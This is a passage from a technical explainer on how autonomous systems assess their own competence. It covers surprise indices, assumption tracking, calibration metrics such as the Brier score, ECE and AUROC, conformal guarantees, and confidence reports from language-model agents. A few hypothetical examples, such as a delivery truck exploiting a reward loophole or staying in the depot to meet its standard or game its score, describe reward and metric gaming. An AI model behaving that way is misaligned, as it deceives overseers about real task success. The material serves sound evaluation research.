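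| Observed move | Probability | Index as defined | Index counting equally likely events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Left | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The published definition works badly when there are only a few possible events. If the truck went straight 98 percent of the time, going straight would have an index of 0.02, which looks like an alarm. An engineer can fix this by also counting the observed event and any others that are equally likely, as in the last column. Statisticians call the result a p-value. For continuous measurements such as position, the two versions give the same answer.

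One wrong turn is weak evidence against the model, but several can be stronger evidence together. If the truck turns left by mistake three times in a row, the sequences that are no more likely than this one have a total probability of 0.048. If the model is correct, a result this unlikely should occur about once in 20 sets of three moves. The number of sequences in the calculation grows from 27 for three moves to about 3.5 billion for twenty.

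Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, found an exact shortcut for calculating the surprise index when measurements follow a joint normal distribution. They calculate the squared distance between the measurements and the predicted average, allowing for the predicted spread and correlations. The index is the probability of a larger squared distance, which they get from a chi-square distribution. For a single measurement, it is 0.32 at one standard deviation from the average and about 0.05 at two.

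If the model is correct, the index is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. Ratheesh and colleagues confirmed this with 100 simulated flights of a spacecraft near a reference orbit. The index quickly rose to 1 when the sensor noise had half the variance the model assumed, and it fell to 0 when the noise had twice the assumed variance.

An index that stays near 1 is therefore also a sign of a poor model, one that predicts more scatter than there is. In the extreme case, if a truck's model gives the gang an equal probability of being at each of the 13 intersections, no observation will be surprising, but the truck can't use the model to avoid the gang. An engineer should average the index over many observations and investigate if the average is far from 0.5 in either direction.

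Another test used a learned controller that corrects the spacecraft's course. The index averaged about 0.5 while the spacecraft followed the expected orbit and dropped when it began to stray, which happened earlier when its starting position varied more than in training. The test needed no access to the controller's inner workings. However, the index detects a deviation only after it has begun. It also requires a lot of computation as measurements accumulate, so the test used 100 per orbit.

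### Before there are any data

Before its first delivery on a new road network, the truck has no log to test. Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the model has the properties that safe planning requires. For example, an engineer could use formal methods, which prove statements about every state in a model, to check that the truck always has at least some minimum probability of escaping the gang. If the model comes from a simulator, the engineer could also measure how much the simulator differs from the real world.

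Failing such a check can reveal a mistake, such as a junction with no way out in the model where the map shows a road. Passing is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model in which the gang never moves would also pass. Until the truck has driven on the network, its score for model validity should carry a label such as "not yet tested against observations".

### Reassessing after a surprise

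During a task, the surprise index can also show when an earlier outcome score is out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Before the task, simulate it many times. Store the predicted distribution of each monitored quantity at each time step, then compute and report the outcome score.
2. At each time step, compare every monitored quantity with its stored prediction and find the lowest surprise index.
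3. If the lowest index is at or below a threshold, δ, simulate the rest of the task from the current state. Replace the stored predictions and report a new outcome score.
4. Otherwise, carry on with the old score.

They tested it on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three destinations on a 50 × 50 grid. Craters could break the robot, and dust made its movements less reliable. The robot monitored how many craters and dust zones it could see within ten squares, with δ = 0.05, and headed for the destination with the highest outcome score. Ten steps into some of the runs, the researchers moved all the obstacles without updating the robot's map.

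Over 100 attempts in each condition, the robot that reassessed itself made significantly more deliveries in the changed environment than one that assessed itself only at the start. When the obstacles did not move, the two did equally well, and both did better than a robot that chose its destination at random. In a second experiment, the reported confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

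These results show the combined value of reassessing and changing course, because the robot that assessed itself only once also had to keep its first destination. They are weaker evidence that surprise is a good trigger for reassessment. A fairer test would include a robot that reassessed itself just as often but at random times.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, used the lowest surprise index as a score for model validity, which gave FaMSeC a working version of a third factor. They tested it in simulation and in a laboratory on a small wheeled robot that followed a planned path. In the laboratory, sandbags served as the rough ground and a cardboard box blocked the path. The table shows the average score over 20 runs in each condition.

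| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The score fell when the model was wrong, as it should. But the 0.88 and 0.91 are suspiciously high. The robot monitored three coordinates, and the lowest of three independent indices averages only 0.25 when the model is correct. The predictions were probably spread much more widely than the robot's real movements. In a related experiment, the researchers kept the predicted spread at about one metre or more, to avoid predictions with no spread. With that spread and δ = 0.05, the robot could be almost two metres from its expected position, in a test area only four metres wide, without triggering a new assessment.

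A more precise model would instead cause false alarms. Even if the model were perfect, each coordinate would fall below 0.05 on 5 percent of checks, and at least one of three independent coordinates would do so on 14 percent. With one check per second, a 60-second drive would average eight or nine false alarms. An engineer can reduce these by lowering δ or by waiting for several surprising observations in a row.

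A false alarm wastes time because it triggers a new outcome score, which took about 46 seconds to compute because it required ten runs of a detailed simulator. A surprise check took only 0.003 seconds on average. Recomputing the score every second of a 60-second drive would take about 46 minutes. Computing it once at the start and again after each of two surprises, such as a rough patch and then a wall, would take about two minutes and 20 seconds in total. The actual time saved depends on how often surprises happen.

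Conlon and colleagues tested seven values of the threshold δ, from 0 to 1. At 0 the robot assessed itself once, and at 1 it did so almost continuously. Higher thresholds brought the reported scores closer to those from an assessment at every time step, but took more computing time. They counted this agreement as accuracy, but both sets of scores came from the same simulator, so an error in it would affect both. They suggest a high threshold for a Mars rover, which should notice trouble early, and a low one for a food delivery robot, for which needless pauses matter more.

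The algorithm checks each quantity separately, so it can miss an unlikely combination. Suppose the model predicts that the truck and the gang will be on the same side of the river, with east and west equally likely. Finding the truck in the east and the gang in the west should be impossible according to the model, but neither position is surprising by itself. Calculating the index for both positions together would reveal the error.

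A surprise can also be good news. If the gang's motorcycles have broken down, the truck's model may be badly wrong, but the new outcome score should be higher than the old one. The surprise index shows only that something has changed, so the robot has to run a new simulation to determine whether the change matters. Before it does, it must add what it has learned to its model. Conlon and colleagues' robot did this by adding each obstacle its sensors detected to the simulator.

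A builder who uses their 2024 paper should also correct the formula for the outcome score, which omits a logarithm. The printed formula can't give a score below 0.5, yet the robot reported "very bad" confidence, meaning a score under 0.25, when an obstacle blocked its way.

### Tracking the designers' assumptions

An alternative method, assumption-alignment tracking, checks directly for failed assumptions and learns from past runs how much each failure matters. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, gives the example of a simulated robot that must reach its charger before a deadline. The robot's mapping software assumes that the camera image is up to date and that nothing except the charger is red. Its planner assumes that nothing else moves, and its controller assumes that the robot drives straight.

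The designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each assumption as the robot runs. They add a few progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered. The robot then performs the task many times, in good conditions and with deliberate faults. For each moment of these runs, the software stores the checkers' readings and the ratio η, the time the robot still needed divided by the time its planner predicted.

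During a new run, the software finds the stored moments with the most similar readings and uses their ratios to correct the planner's estimate:

predicted finishing time = time elapsed + η × planned time remaining

Suppose a truck has been driving for 4 minutes, its planner estimates 6 more, and the deadline is 12 minutes after the start. The three most similar moments have ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by similarity. Scaling the planner's 6 minutes by these ratios gives finishing times of 10.6, 11.2 and 13 minutes after the start. The first two meet the deadline, so the predicted probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

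Cao and colleagues tested the method on the charger task, a simulated maze and a real robot arm that arranged coloured blocks. On the charger task, the robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four layouts. In all three tasks, the method distinguished successful runs from failures well by the halfway point. It distinguished them much sooner in the charger and block tasks, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene, than in the maze, where the robot could sense only its immediate surroundings.

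Alignment checkers were better early in a task, but progress checkers sometimes caught problems that alignment checkers missed. In one test, a person kept moving each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker meant to detect moving objects did not work properly, and the training runs had included nothing similar, so the alignment checkers alone still predicted success. The progress checkers indicated a probable failure after 30 to 40 seconds, but they were slow to predict success again once the person stopped.

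Neither kind worked well when the researchers damaged the charger robot's wheel so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the damage was worse than any in the training runs, and the software kept predicting success for some time. A surprise check on the robot's position might have helped, since it compares where the robot is with where it predicted it would be and needs no examples of past failures.

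*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) later trained a second model to estimate whether the first prediction is right. One of its four inputs is the average distance between the current readings and the most similar past ones. A large distance means the robot has little relevant experience, as with the damaged wheel. The other inputs are the first prediction's own probability, the share of the task completed, and the time used so far as a share of the predicted total. On the charger and block tasks, the second model was very good at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

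Cao and colleagues accept Israelsen and colleagues' objection that designers may be unable to list every assumption, but their results suggest that a full list may be unnecessary. Progress checkers respond to the combined effect of many assumptions, including unlisted ones. On the charger task, every subset of checkers the researchers tried did much better than chance from the start, and the sensor checkers alone did well with relatively little programming. That result partly reflects the faults they chose, which affected only the camera and the wheels. A different subset might have done better with a moving obstacle.

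The method also accounts for violated assumptions that do no harm, because it learns from past runs how much delay tends to follow each pattern of violations. If a noisy camera never slowed the robot in training, it will hardly affect the prediction.

A more serious objection is the effort involved, since the charger robot ran on about 1,100 lines of code and its self-assessment took more than 2,700. Cao and colleagues hope that common robotics libraries will eventually include reusable checkers, but they have not shown this. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a system can exploit a loophole in its rewards without violating any assumption. A truck that earns its arrival reward every time it enters the destination might drive in and out all day while every checker reports normal conditions.

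A builder with a good simulator and few records of failure would probably do better with the event-triggered method. Assumption tracking suits a robot that repeats similar tasks and can practise with deliberate faults. An engineer can also use the assumption checkers to see which assumption failed.

### Correctness and coverage of the user's intent

Israelsen and colleagues divide intent alignment into correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the model ranks outcomes as the user would. Coverage is whether the model contains everything the user cares about.

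An engineer can test correctness by asking the user to choose between outcomes. In the earlier "quick but careful" delivery example, the truck could take a quick, risky route or a slow, safer one. With the rewards used there, the planner picks the slow route only if the penalty for capture is more than about 1,667 points. If the dispatcher says she would take the slow route but the software has set the penalty at 1,000, the rewards are wrong. After 20 such questions, the share of answers that match the planner's choices would be a simple score for correctness.

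The score should compare choices, not reward numbers, because different numbers can lead to the same choice. Penalties of 2,000 and 5,000, for example, lead to the same choice between these two routes. Instead of asking questions, an engineer could use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, and compare the result with the truck's rewards. This works best if the person's behaviour reflects what they want, but a dispatcher who always sends trucks by the quick route may not know about the other one.

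Coverage is a harder problem because the missing item may not appear in any of the questions. The truck's states record only its own position and the gang's. The dispatcher may also want the doughnuts to arrive unbroken, but no reward over those states can distinguish a gentle drive from one with hard braking at every junction. She might agree with the planner on all 20 questions and still receive broken doughnuts.

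One sign of a gap is that the user sees a difference between two deliveries that the model treats as identical. An engineer could show the dispatcher recordings of two runs with the same route and arrival time and ask whether she prefers one. If she does, something she cares about is missing from the model. But this test finds only the gaps that the chosen recordings reveal.

Israelsen and colleagues say that a coverage score should rise when a designer adds a relevant variable and fall when the designer removes one. They say it should also be the same for models that describe the task equally well, of which there are infinitely many. Counting variables doesn't meet this second requirement, because one model may describe the gang's position with a single intersection number and another with two map coordinates.

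They knew of no technique that could produce such a score. To measure what the model leaves out, an engineer needs a complete account of what matters, and the user can rarely supply one in advance. If one existed, the designer could build the model from it. Which features a system needs to represent is also an open question for AI in general, so it is unlikely to be solved for delivery trucks alone.

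Israelsen and colleagues speculate that language models could help by interviewing users about their goals. Some recent software agents already ask the user questions when they estimate that a request is unclear, as in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026). Such questions can correct a misunderstanding and sometimes uncover a missing goal, but they don't measure coverage, since an agent may not ask about a gap it hasn't detected.

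### Learning from past experience

Past experience can include facts that the model can't represent. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices make the gang change its habits. It might give up a chase after a fixed number of steps, or wait in ambush where escape is difficult. The truck's designers didn't foresee either strategy, but another company's trucks may already have met the gang that week. The truck could use their experience to adjust its confidence before its own model was updated.

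The main difficulty is deciding how much each past run should count. Suppose the truck has succeeded on one of its four deliveries on a road network, while other trucks have succeeded on 45 of 50 deliveries elsewhere. If every run counts equally, the success rate is 46/54, or 85 percent. If each run by another truck counts a tenth as much as one of the truck's own, the rate is (1 + 4.5)/(4 + 5), or 61 percent. If only the truck's own runs count, it is 25 percent. The right weight depends on how similar the roads and trucks are, which the totals don't show.

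One working solution is assumption-alignment tracking, which weights past moments by how closely their checker readings match the current ones. Cao and colleagues also describe several earlier approaches. Burghouts and colleagues had a robot first decide whether it knew its surroundings. If it did, it generalised from earlier experience, and if not, it asked a person about its competence. Frasca and colleagues estimated a complex task's chance of success from the known chances for its basic steps. For example, if loading succeeds 98 percent of the time, driving 85 percent and unloading 97 percent, a new delivery that combines them should succeed about 81 percent of the time, assuming the steps are independent.

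Records of past tasks can also be biased. If dispatchers cancel every delivery for which the truck reports low confidence, the log will contain mostly easy runs, and its success rate will overestimate the truck's chance of completing a difficult one. Cancelled deliveries also leave no result to show whether the low confidence was justified. A company could reduce these problems by recording the predicted difficulty of each run and occasionally approving a doubtful one when a failure would do little harm.

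FaMSeC does not yet have a formula for this factor. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a system could learn how its earlier scores related to its later results, and use this to correct new scores. They don't specify how to measure the similarity of two tasks, how quickly to discount old runs, or how many bad results should outweigh a favourable simulation. Until somebody settles these questions, a builder can instead show the dispatcher how many attempts the system has made, how many succeeded, and how the conditions differed from today's.

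## Testing whether the reported confidence is accurate

An autonomous truck uses the same model to plan its route and to predict how the route will turn out, so an error that makes the plan worse, such as leaving out ambushes, can also raise the truck's confidence in it. This is the central objection to machine self-confidence, and Israelsen and colleagues raise it themselves.

Overconfidence in an autonomous system has been compared to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. In Dunning's account, people need the same knowledge to judge the work as to do it, so those who lack it can't see what they are getting wrong. A machine can end up in the same position without any human bias, because a single faulty model can impair both its performance and its assessment of that performance.

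This happens with world models, the neural networks that many robots now use to predict what will follow from their actions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took recordings of successful robot-arm tasks, altered the actions (by weakening the grip, for example), and ran the altered versions in simulation to see which ones failed. On one set of tasks, a released world model predicted success for 79 percent of the 484 failures. On another set it did so for only 2.5 percent, but that was because it predicted failure for nearly every run, including 99.7 percent of the successes. It did no better than chance at telling failures from successes on either set.

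### Two safeguards and a loophole

Two features of FaMSeC offer some protection against inaccurate confidence reports. Its factors act as checks on each other, so a low score for model validity is a reason to doubt a high outcome score. The competency standard also comes from outside the system, so the truck can't raise its confidence by lowering the standard.

Israelsen and colleagues call this protection limited, because most of the data behind the scores still come from the agent's own version of the task. A model validity score can reveal the missing ambushes only after real observations have contradicted the model. A fixed standard of "arrive within ten steps" doesn't help either if only the simulated truck meets it.

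The system may also pursue the standard instead of the task. If the standard is "no capture within ten steps", a truck that never leaves the depot always meets it and can correctly report full confidence, but it delivers no doughnuts. Israelsen and colleagues warn that designers could cause this by accident if they base the standard only on rewards and the reward function happens to favour such behaviour. Testing the truck's predictions would not reveal the problem, because the predictions are accurate, so the dispatcher has to notice that the standard doesn't require the truck to arrive.

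### DARPA's four criteria

Because of these limits, evaluators need to compare the reports with real results. DARPA's programme on competency-aware learning asked its contractors to propose metrics for four properties, which Israelsen and colleagues summarise as questions:

| Criterion | Question | How the truck could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects competence? | It ignores rain |
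| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? | It includes rain but treats it as harmless |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | It reports 0.9 and succeeds on 60 percent of runs |
| Reliability | Does the agent maintain the level it reported? | It succeeds on 90 percent of runs in May and 60 percent in June |

The metrics were for agents that did not use their own reports to improve their performance, so the reports could be tested separately from the agents.

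One contractor, BAE Systems, worked with a simulated car that estimates its distance to obstacles from camera images. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and a second model that learned which conditions affect the distance-estimating model. It reports coverage above 95 percent. Correctness was 90 percent when the second model predicted the single "strategy" (a pattern of activity inside the car's network) that the car would use, and 100 percent when it predicted only the likely mix of strategies. Fidelity was 80 percent for a summary over a few combinations of conditions and 99 percent with the full set. The paper defines reliability as how often the car meets the operator's requirements, but gives no figure for it.

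These percentages are hard to compare with other contractors' because each chose its own metrics. Planer and Sierchio also base fidelity on the Brier score, for which lower is better, without explaining how they turned it into a percentage. If they subtracted it from 1, a system that always reported a probability of 0.5 would get 75 percent.

### Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported probability of success, f, and the result, o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

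Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A perfect score is 0. Three trucks that each report the same probability before every delivery would score as follows:

| Reported probability | Actual success rate | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 in 10 | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 5 in 10 | 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 5 in 100 | 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² | 0.0475 |

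The third truck has the best score, though it is by far the worst at deliveries. For a constant report, the score equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the reported confidence and p is the success rate. The first term is the error in the report, which is zero for the first and third trucks. The second term measures how unpredictable the results are, and it is small for any truck that nearly always fails. An evaluator should therefore compare Brier scores only on the same tasks, and should give the success rate as well. Training a truck's driving to improve its Brier score would also be unwise, because a truck can get a perfect score by staying in the depot and reporting zero confidence.

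The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a system gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of success. Logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, but *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that it penalizes confident failures much more heavily. If a robot fails after reporting 0.99, its Brier penalty is 0.98 and its logarithmic penalty is 4.6. If it fails after reporting 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still about 1, but the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2.

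Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how closely the reported probabilities match the success rates. The evaluator sorts the reported probabilities into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the success rate. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

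Suppose half of a truck's deliveries are on easy routes, where 90 percent succeed, and half are on hard routes, where 30 percent do. Here are three ways it could report its confidence:

| Report on easy routes | Report on hard routes | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The second set of reports has a perfect ECE, although it can't help a dispatcher choose between routes. The third set has the same AUROC as the first, although its probabilities are half what they should be. The first set has the best Brier score, as it should, but the third has the worst, even though an engineer could repair it by doubling every probability. An evaluator who reports all three measures can see which kind of problem a system has.

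"Calibration" sometimes refers to how well a robot's confidence ranks tasks by success rate, rather than how accurate its reported probabilities are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures it mainly by the rank correlation between a robot's uncertainty and its success rate on each task. A robot that reported confidence of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for tasks with success rates of 90, 50 and 10 percent would score perfectly.

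### Correcting the numbers

When a score ranks tasks well but its probabilities are wrong, an engineer can fit a curve that maps the reported probabilities to observed success rates. Platt calibration fits an S-shaped logistic curve, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls. Cao and colleagues tried both on their robot arm, using data held out from the original training. Platt calibration reduced the ECE from 24.4 to 1.8 percent, and isotonic regression reduced it to 3.1 percent. The AUROC stayed at 0.774 because neither method substantially changes the order of the predictions.

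Adding the extra data to the original model's training set instead raised the AUROC to 0.886, which means the robot got better at telling successes from failures. But the ECE was still 17.1 percent, so its probabilities were not trustworthy.

A robot can also collect the necessary data as it works. In *CAPEX* (2026), a robot refits its stated probabilities after each attempt at a task and uses the corrected values to decide how much of a plan to carry out before looking again. The correction becomes less reliable the more the next attempt differs from past ones.

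### Turning an outcome score into a probability

Because FaMSeC's usual outcome score isn't a probability, an evaluator can use it directly only for AUROC. The other measures require a probability, and the simplest way to get one is to count how many of the simulated runs met the standard. If 83 of 100 did, the probability to test is 0.83. If only the score was saved and the engineer computed it with α = 0, the probability is (score + 1)/2.

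If all 100 simulated runs succeed, the estimated probability of success is 1, and one real failure would make the logarithmic loss infinite. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count lowers the estimate to 101/102, or about 0.99, which keeps the loss finite and is more sensible after only 100 runs.

Some systems report their confidence only as a word. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations and reported one of five labels, with "good" covering scores from 0.25 to 0.75. An evaluator can measure how often the robot succeeds when it reports each label and check that this rate rises from "very bad" to "very good". The section "Reporting self-confidence to the person in charge" covers whether a supervisor takes "good" to mean the measured success rate.

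The other four factors are harder to test because there is no agreed true value to compare them with. For example, nobody has the optimal policy for a large task or a full record of the dispatcher's preferences. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the Brier score could be adapted to solver quality and model validity if suitable data existed, but they leave this as an open problem.

In the meantime, an evaluator can test the model validity score indirectly by dividing completed deliveries into those with high and low scores and comparing the accuracy of the outcome predictions in each group. If the predictions are just as accurate when the score is low, the score isn't working as a check on them.

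### Results for robots with learned world models

The most direct published tests of outcome predictions are two studies with simulated robots. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained a world model on recordings of random movements. Given only the starting state, the model simulated many complete runs, and the share that succeeded was the reported probability of success. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart had to keep a pole upright, and Pusher, in which a two-jointed arm had to push a ball to a target.

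Acharya, Russell and Ahmed then also accounted for uncertainty about the model itself in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (2023). They trained several networks on the same data, so that disagreement between them would reflect gaps in the data. Another model learned the remaining differences between the networks' forecasts and the recorded runs. The new tasks were a version of Pusher with a time limit and a drone that had to reach a location in time while carrying a load of unknown weight.

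The table compares the Brier scores of each study's new model with those of a common alternative, a network that predicts each next state as a normal distribution.

| Task | Forecasts | New model | Normal-distribution network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (2022) | 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.218 |
| Pusher (2022) | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| Pusher, ample data (2023) | 250 | 0.072 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, a tenth of the data (2023) | 250 | 0.061 | 0.539 |
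| Drone, ample data (2023) | 250 | 0.190 | 0.712 |
| Drone, limited data (2023) | 250 | 0.245 | 0.782 |

The new models performed best in every comparison. In 2022 the researchers also plotted reported probabilities against observed success rates for Pusher. The new model's curve was the closest to the ideal diagonal but did not lie on it.

The scores are harder to judge on their own. A system that always reports 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so the drone with limited data did hardly better than a system with no information. A score of 0.088 is impressive if half the attempts succeed, but if 90 percent do, always reporting 0.9 would score almost the same, 0.09. The slightly better Pusher score with less data is probably noise, since 250 forecasts are too few to distinguish 0.072 from 0.061.

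A good score on one test also didn't carry over to another. In 2022 the new model scored 0.119 on Pusher with random disturbances. In 2023 the researchers used the same type of model as a second comparison, and it scored 0.391 on their new version of Pusher, even with ample data. The two tests defined success differently, so the second result isn't a failed replication of the first. Still, an engineer who had relied on the first result would have badly misjudged how the model would do on the second task.

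Later work has found similar problems in more advanced world models. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a world model for a four-legged robot. The model measures its uncertainty by how much five networks disagree. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, the disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6 percent of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation, instead of the expected 68 percent or so. This is partly because the software starts each network's next step from the average of all five predictions, so their differences can't build up as the real errors do. When Singh let each network continue from its own prediction, the figure rose to 33 percent.

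These errors were in the robot's predicted movements, but such errors can also make a predicted chance of success wrong. Suppose a truck is predicted to arrive in 8 minutes, with a standard deviation of half a minute, and its deadline is in 9 minutes. If arrival times follow a normal distribution, its predicted chance of arriving on time is 98 percent. If the standard deviation is really 2 minutes, the actual chance is 69 percent.

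*DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual success rates for 24 combinations of robot task, policy and difficulty. The baseline world model's predictions were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and it was especially likely to overestimate the success rate when the actual rate was low. Extra training on alternative actions reduced the average error to 7.1 points. The improved model's overall bias was only 0.4 points because most of its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

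Xu and colleagues also retrained their world model on altered actions that they had run to check the results. On the first set of tasks, the share of failures that the model wrongly predicted would succeed fell from 79 to 30 percent, and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74. But the share of successes that it wrongly predicted would fail rose from about 31 to 38 percent. On the set where it had predicted that almost everything would fail, it improved very little. Retraining on real failures can reduce the self-judgement problem, but the benefit may not extend to other tasks.

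### Guarantees and their assumptions

Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on how often predictions will be wrong, even if the model behind them is poor. Suppose a company has records of 99 deliveries that it didn't use to build its truck's planner. For each one, an engineer calculates how much later the truck arrived than the planner predicted, then sorts the delays from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 2 minutes, the engineer can add 2 minutes to the planner's next estimate, and the truck will arrive by then with a probability of at least 90 percent. This works because the new delay is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below 2 minutes.

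The places are equally likely only if the new delivery comes from the same conditions as the old ones. In *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) set an error limit of 1.7 percent for a system that recognises 43 types of traffic sign. The error rate was exactly 1.7 percent on separate images in random order. It rose to 5.6 percent on video sequences of a car approaching a sign, because successive frames resemble each other and the sign is small and blurred in the early ones. They reduced the errors by waiting for several identical answers in a row, which made the decision slower.

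A new policy can also break the condition, even if the world model stays the same, because it takes the robot into different situations. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) examines this problem, partly with data from a physical robot arm. The guarantee also holds only on average. If a fifth of the days are wet, a 90 percent guarantee could hold even though the truck meets its limit on 98 percent of dry days and only 58 percent of wet ones.

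Formal verification gives a different kind of guarantee, a mathematical proof about every possible run in a model. According to Israelsen and colleagues, these methods can give definite yes-or-no answers when nothing is random. With random events, as in the doughnut delivery, they need much more computing and can often give only cautious approximations or a limit on the probability of failure.

A proof also applies only to the model of the system. In their proof for the pipeline inspection vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues left out the neural network that reads the sonar because it was too complex, and instead assumed a limit on its errors. The vehicle's estimate of whether that assumption holds is a confidence report, so it needs the same calibration tests as any other.

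### A test procedure

A builder can test a self-confidence signal in six steps. The same steps apply to software agents, although the section "Confidence reports from agents built on language models" describes some further difficulties.

1. **Freeze the system and the plan.** Fix the software, the competency standard and the measures before collecting any results. Singh recorded most of the decision rules publicly before running the tests they applied to, which stops a researcher from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

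2. **Hold out whole tasks.** Use road networks and starting positions that played no part in training the model, fitting the surrogate or correcting the probabilities. Keep all the data from one delivery together, because its time steps are not independent. Singh had thousands of time steps but only four independent trajectories for some comparisons. Even if all four favour one model, the exact test that Singh used can't give a p-value below 1/8.

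3. **Record the probability first, then run the task.** Include tasks with low reported confidence, in a simulator or wherever a failure would do little harm. If the system updates its report during the task, compare reports made at the same stage, since the result is easier to predict near the end. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) extends the Brier score to such reports.

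4. **Collect enough trials at each confidence level.** If the true success rate is 80 percent, the observed rate will usually be within about 16 percentage points of it after 25 trials, 8 points after 100 and 4 points after 400. Five confidence levels with 100 trials each therefore require 500 deliveries. With small samples, even a perfect system appears to have errors: at a true rate of 50 percent, ten trials give an average gap of 12 points.

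5. **Change the conditions and report each one separately.** Cao and colleagues tested their simulated robot with a noisy or distorted camera, a changed speed, a tendency to veer off course, and several combinations of these. At least one change should be of a kind that the system never met in training. Pooled results can hide serious errors, because a truck that reports 0.8 everywhere and succeeds on 95 percent of dry runs and 65 percent of wet ones looks perfectly calibrated if half the runs are wet.

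6. **Compare the signal with a constant.** Calculate the Brier score that the system would have got by reporting its average success rate from earlier tasks every time. If the signal doesn't beat this on the held-out tasks, the dispatcher would do as well with a single number printed on the side of the truck.

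## Confidence reports from agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. Software sends the model a task and a record of events so far, and the model writes its next action as text, such as a search or a command. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. Usually nobody has written down the states, transition probabilities and rewards of a task such as booking a meeting room, so an engineer can't simulate the task 10,000 times or compute FaMSeC's outcome and solver scores in the usual way.

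To get a confidence number, engineers can also ask the model to state its confidence, run the agent several times and compare the attempts, or fit a formula to records of past successes and failures. With any of these methods, they still have to specify the standard of success. A model asked only for "your confidence" might report the chance that its next search will work, when the manager wants the chance that she will have a room by noon.

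### Asking the model

In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, the researchers collect stated confidence before the work begins:

1. Give the model the task instruction, without access to the computer it will work on.
2. Ask for its probability of success as a number from 0 to 1.
3. Ask five times and take the average, since a model's replies vary.
4. Run the agent on the same task several times and compare the average with its success rate.

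This costs five short replies per task. Averaging reduces the chance variation between replies, but any bias that all five share remains.

An engineer can also ask for a confidence estimate after the work is done, which gives the model more evidence but costs more. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the first, inspect finished code and estimate the chance that it was correct. Each review took about 13 steps and cost 23 cents, or about 23 steps and 52 cents when they told the agent to look for bugs first.

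The wording of the question matters too. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompts on agents that played the video game Minecraft. The 30 tasks ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. Each cell gives the calibration error (ECE, lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better).

| Prompt | GPT-4V | MineLLM | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer and confidence together | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
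| Judge the answer in a separate session | 0.21 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.16 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.72 |
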